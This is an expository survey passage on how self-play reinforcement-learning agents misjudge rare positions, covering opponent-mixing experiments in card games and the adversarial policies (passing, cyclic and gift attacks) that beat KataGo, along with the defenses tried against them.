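Singh then replaced the training partner with a random player in 20% of episodes. Over ten runs, the win rate against random play after 12,000 episodes averaged 77.1%, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. The original collapse to 21.6% comes from one run, so its typical size is uncertain, but all ten mixed runs ended well above that.

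Because the random player was now part of both training and testing, the result shows that playing a small share of games against a known type of opponent can preserve an agent's ability against it, but not that the agent can handle an unfamiliar one. Mixing in random opponents was not enough by itself. When Singh kept them but stopped scaling the network's inputs to a common range, the agent won only 12.6% of its games against random play. When Singh instead replaced the bootstrapped advantages with observed returns, it won 9.6%. Each figure comes from a single run.

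In the ten mixed runs, the critic's explained variance rose toward 1. But its targets were bootstrapped, so, as in the language-model experiments, this doesn't show that the estimates match actual returns, especially against a new opponent.

### Strong against outsiders, weak within the league

The best opponents for training also depend on whom the agent will meet later. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Each training run lasted 1.25 million games against a pool of fixed opponents and frozen copies of the learner. As the copies accumulated, they took up a growing share of the games.

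Two of the recipes differed only in whether at least 40% of opponent choices had to come from the fixed players. The table also includes the recipe that did best in a playoff among the 20 top-rated agents. Lower numbers are better in the first and last columns.

| Recipe | Win rate of two language models against it | Win rate against random play | Win rate against a rule-based program | Average playoff rank |
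|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied fixed opponents, 40% minimum | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| Same opponents, no minimum | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| Best recipe in the playoff | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

The recipe with the 40% minimum was the best against every outsider but near the bottom among trained agents. Ananda Kumar suggests that playing mostly against copies of itself teaches an agent to beat strong players with a similar style, while playing fixed opponents teaches it to handle different kinds of play. Testing this would require training with several minimum shares, and each recipe was trained with only one random seed.

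The random player and the rule-based program were in the training pool, so only the language models were new opponents. The results against them still support the same conclusion, since the minimum halved the language models' win rate. The results also suggest that a single ranking can't fully describe the agents. Among the top 20 agents, 15% of the groups of three beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Chance could explain some of these circles, but the lower-rated agent was clearly ahead in 26 of the 190 pairs.

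All 20 agents in the playoff were trained without a critic, but separate PPO runs did train critics. In those runs, the recipe with the 40% minimum had the lowest value loss, 0.116, compared with 0.150 for a recipe in which the agent played almost entirely against copies of itself. But Ananda Kumar measured each critic on games from its own training. A fixed opponent is easier to predict than a changing one, so the lower loss may reflect an easier task rather than a more accurate critic.

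### When the current self was the best opponent

Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, found a case where adding past opponents didn't help. Big 2 is a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of all their cards. Patwa trained agents for 320,000 games each and tested each one against three copies of a rule-based player, where an equally good agent would win 25% of the time.

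| Opponents during training | PPO | Monte Carlo value learning |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| Earlier versions | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| The rule-based player | 37.8% | 29.9% |

Both methods did best when the agent trained against its current self, even compared with training against the rule-based player used in the test. This training also gave the best results against two weaker types of opponent. Patwa suggests that playing older versions wastes games on mistakes the agent has already learned to exploit, and that playing a single fixed opponent produces too narrow a range of positions.

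The differences are small. With 1,000 test games, each win rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and each combination was trained only once. Current self-play also gave the agent about four times as much experience per game, because it learned from all four seats instead of the one it learned from against the rule-based player. Part of self-play's advantage may therefore come from more data.

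Still, the result agrees with AlphaStar's experiment, where playing only past versions also produced weaker agents on a limited budget. This is because an agent that beats an old version 99% of the time learns almost nothing new from most games. The variance of the outcome is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for an even match. AlphaStar's league sometimes weighted its choice of opponents by this variance, x(1 − x) for a win probability x, which favors even matches.

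Past opponents are most useful when strategies beat one another in a cycle or when the agent has begun to forget how to beat those opponents. In Big 2, Patwa reports no sign of this forgetting. Combining current and past opponents, as AlphaStar does, seems generally better than using either alone, but the right proportion probably depends on the game and the training budget.

### What a win rate reveals about values

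A win rate measures the true value of the starting position for a given policy and opponent, but not what the critic predicted. AlphaStar doesn't use its critic when it plays people, and Ananda Kumar's best agents had no critic.

Patwa's Monte Carlo agents provide more direct evidence, because they choose the move with the highest value estimate. A higher win rate suggests that their estimates rank the moves better. The estimates could still be inaccurate, since an equal error in all of them wouldn't change which move the agent chooses.

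Mixing opponents can make individual estimates less accurate. Suppose an agent wins 50% of its games against its training partner and 77% against a random player, which it meets in 20% of games. Before the first move, when the agent can't tell which opponent it has, the best single estimate of its chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.554. This is right on average, but 0.054 too high against the partner and 0.216 too low against the random player. The opponent's moves may later reveal which one it is, and a critic whose state includes those moves can then give a different estimate for each.

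None of these experiments checked the critic's estimates separately for each opponent, including opponents not used in training. Even such a check could easily leave out a rare strategy like the cannon rush.

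## Searching for positions that a trained agent misjudges

Researchers have searched for rare positions that a trained agent misjudges by training a second agent only to beat the first. They freeze the first agent so that it can't adapt. The best-studied target is KataGo, a program that learned Go by self-play and is stronger than the best humans. An opponent trained this way won almost every game by steering KataGo into positions that its network badly misjudged. KataGo now evaluates most of these positions correctly, but newly trained opponents have kept finding others.

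### Average error and worst-case error

Let d(s) be the share of visits that go to state s. An audit of ordinary games measures something like

average error = Σ d(s) |V(s) − v(s)|

A state with d(s) near zero adds almost nothing to this sum, however wrong its estimate is. The *worst-case error* is the largest value of |V(s) − v(s)| across all states, including rare ones. Training mostly reduces the average error, because the agent makes most of its corrections in the states it visits most.

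An opponent can change d by making moves that turn a rare position into a common one. It can also change v, because a position that is safe against one player may be lost against another.

In game theory, a policy's *exploitability* is how much better the best possible opponent does against it than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that any opponent that beats the policy gives a lower bound on its exploitability.

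### How KataGo learns its value estimates

KataGo's network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), the program plays complete games against itself and uses the final win or loss as the target for every position it records from that game. This is Monte Carlo estimation, with no bootstrapping. The penalty for each position is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual result. If the estimate is 0.99, the penalty is 0.01 if the player wins and 4.6 if the player loses. Over many games, the average penalty is lowest when the estimate equals the share of games won.

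A whole game gives only one noisy result. KataGo's main training run in Wu's paper recorded 241 million positions from 4.2 million games, or about 57 positions per result. KataGo therefore also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board at the end. If the network misjudges one corner and the player loses the game there, the ownership target shows where the mistake was. Wu also randomized the rules and board size.

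These measures make learning faster, but they can't ensure accuracy in positions that self-play rarely reaches. The convergence theorems for values stored in a table require the agent to keep returning to every state. Even after learning from about 57 million games, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked had never seen the vast majority of Go positions, so it had to extrapolate from the ones it had seen.

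### Training an opponent to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, recording only the adversary's own moves for training. When the adversary looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game to a strong opponent, so it first played an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version or to one that searched more. Its network was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about a fiftieth as much computation to evaluate a position.

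The first weakness the adversary found was that KataGo passed too early, which had little to do with how KataGo judged positions. The early passes let the adversary end the game while ahead on points, and it won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

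They repeated the training against the patched version, and the new adversary learned the *cyclic attack*. In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Touching stones of one color form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. In the attack, KataGo builds a large cyclic group, which is a ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside, fills the empty points next to it and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

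Judgment that is good in ordinary Go positions can fail on ring-shaped groups. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives the example of a common rule of thumb that an eye is false, and gives no protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a ring-shaped group, two eyes that look false by this rule can keep the group alive. People also find this confusing at first, but usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

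### Near certainty in lost positions

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing patch when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Each visit adds one position to the tree of continuations that KataGo examines before it moves. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo surpasses the best humans at about 128 visits. The adversary loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats them.

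For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. This estimate dropped sharply shortly before the adversary captured the ring, often only one move before. Since KataGo won 2.7% of the games at 4,096 visits, an estimate of 99% was about 96 percentage points too high against this opponent. The adversary's predictions were less extreme and changed more slowly.

A network produces an estimate even for positions unlike any it has learned from, and nobody can identify those positions from the number alone. An estimate of 0.99 may be based on thousands of comparable games or on a pattern from other positions that doesn't hold in this one.

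The estimate may also have been more accurate in the games KataGo trained on. If neither copy of KataGo tends to play the moves that capture a ring, the ring usually survives and its owner usually wins, so the final results support the high estimate. This is an inference, but researchers could test it by having KataGo play both sides from such positions and counting how often the ring's owner wins.

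More search only partly corrected the estimates. KataGo still lost 82% of games with a million visits per move and 72% with ten million, over 50 games each. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but both are well below 97.3%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo's search method helps explain why the gain was small. It values a move by averaging the network's estimates over the continuations it has examined. If it rates 90 positions after a move at 0.99 and ten others, in which the ring is visibly lost, at 0, the average is still 0.89. Search then lowers the average by spending more visits on the opponent's strongest replies, but it has to find those replies first. Until it does, it mostly averages estimates that share the same mistake, and bootstrapping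 has the same limitation.

Two other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

### Three attempts at a defense

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each.

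The first defense was one that KataGo's developer had already added. From December 2022, 0.08% of self-play games began from positions taken from the cyclic attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the defended program, using only 8% as much computation as the defense had used, and raised its win rate from 0% to 92%.

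For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits per move, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against, as well as the earlier ones. To test the final version, they trained another adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's computation.

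The third defense replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. This change might have prevented the misjudgments if the old design caused them. The new program reached the level of top human players when it searched heavily, but it lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic adversary and 2.5% to the original one.

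The table shows how these results depended on search. The figures for the December 2023 network at both search levels come from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same project.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
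| KataGo, May 2024, more added positions | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had beaten undefended KataGo nearly every time, but the new adversary almost never beat the program from the nine rounds. The last adversary of the series, which had trained for longer, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Adding positions didn't bring steady progress either. In February 2024 the developer added examples from the latest attacks, and the May network still lost more than half of its games to the next adversary.

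One new attack, the *gift attack*, didn't use rings. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't capture one back, because the superko rule forbids any move that repeats an earlier board position. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where they are usually harmless because the stones were played in a different order. The network's predictions for the gift positions didn't change when the developer changed the superko rule. KataGo had trained with varied rules, but the superko rule so rarely affects the result of such a shape that this variety did little to train the network to account for it.

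### Whether self-play is the cause

Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely cause. Several Go programs have the same weakness, including one that uses a vision transformer, so the older network design can't be the whole explanation. These programs all train through self-play. An agent that plays only copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that neither side ever tests. Tseng and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the problem lies in deep learning more generally.

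The nine rounds are evidence that adding opponents isn't enough by itself. Almost a fifth of the games in each round were against an adversary, but the program still failed against small variations of the attack that people found no harder to handle than the original. However, each adversary developed from the one before and all of them attacked rings, so the experiment added many examples of one kind of strategy but little other variety.

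KataGo's developer offers an explanation that fits both findings. Self-play produces few cyclic groups, so the network has little data on them, and what it learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. Rings also vary in many ways. A ring may have a large eye, a small one or none, and its connections may be solid or loose. The stones inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the ring may be making eyes, racing to capture another group, or both. These distinctions allow up to 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations, before counting the size of the ring or the empty points around each group.

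This differs from CoinRun, where randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels greatly improved behavior. Each of those levels corrected the same association between the wall and the reward, whereas in Go, a correction for one kind of ring may do little for another. The positions are probably rare in training because the agent learns through self-play, and a modest number of examples doesn't fix its misjudgments because what it learns from them generalizes poorly.

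A stronger test of the self-play explanation would be to train a Go program against a broad population of opponents and then attack it with a new adversary. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying population methods but did not test them. Such training may not be enough, since human experts could still beat a league-trained StarCraft agent with uncommon strategies.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Volunteers are still training KataGo. They had contributed more than 95 million training games by July 2026, according to its training site, which had added strong new networks in March and April. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But Wu calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", since some combination of ring size, eyes and surrounding groups can always fall outside those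 examples.

Targeted training can also make a network less accurate outside its target. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a network that trained for a few months only on small 9-by-9 boards, including many positions that the main networks had misjudged. It is among the strongest networks for that size, but the page warns that it will no longer judge positions on other sizes accurately. Even on 9-by-9 boards, Wu found many lines of play where its evaluations were doubtful.

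In the summer of 2026, KataGo also released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a note from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. No adversarial test of these networks seems to have been published yet. The earlier vision transformer was smaller and weaker, so the new networks may not fail as it did, but its failure gives no reason to assume that the change of design has removed the problem.

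Value estimates can also mislead when the players differ in strength, as a match in July 2026 illustrates. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, while KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). The report put Shin's chance of winning at the start of the last game at 99%, yet KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals who had the same head start. The figure presumably came from a Go program and describes a game between two equally strong players. Shin won the last game by securing territory and avoiding complicated fights, and nothing in the report suggests a cyclic attack.

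### What adversarial searches can establish

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and gives others games to examine. Players soon reproduced the cyclic attack against several programs. But a win alone doesn't show which part of the agent failed. In the passing attack, the immediate fault was in KataGo's choice of move. For the cyclic attack, the evidence about value estimates comes from the predictions that Wang and colleagues recorded during the games.

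A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did relatively poorly against the version of KataGo it had trained against, which could have been mistaken for a successful defense. The last adversary then beat all of those versions, even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

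An adversary also doesn't show how many weaknesses an agent has. KataGo's developer points out that once an adversary finds a weakness it can exploit, it has little incentive to look for more. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches more widely. Without training an opponent, it looks for a varied collection of situations in which an agent does badly.

Researchers can check all of an agent's judgments only in a solved game. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) describes a study of Awari, a board game with a database of perfect play. Two top programs that people had thought almost perfect chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

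An adversary's win rate doesn't measure how often an agent will meet such positions in normal use. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. Wu describes cyclic groups as very rare in the training games, though probably not absent. For someone using KataGo to review ordinary games, its average accuracy is the more useful measure. The worst case matters when an opponent is looking for mistakes, or when the agent's surroundings change enough to make rare positions common.
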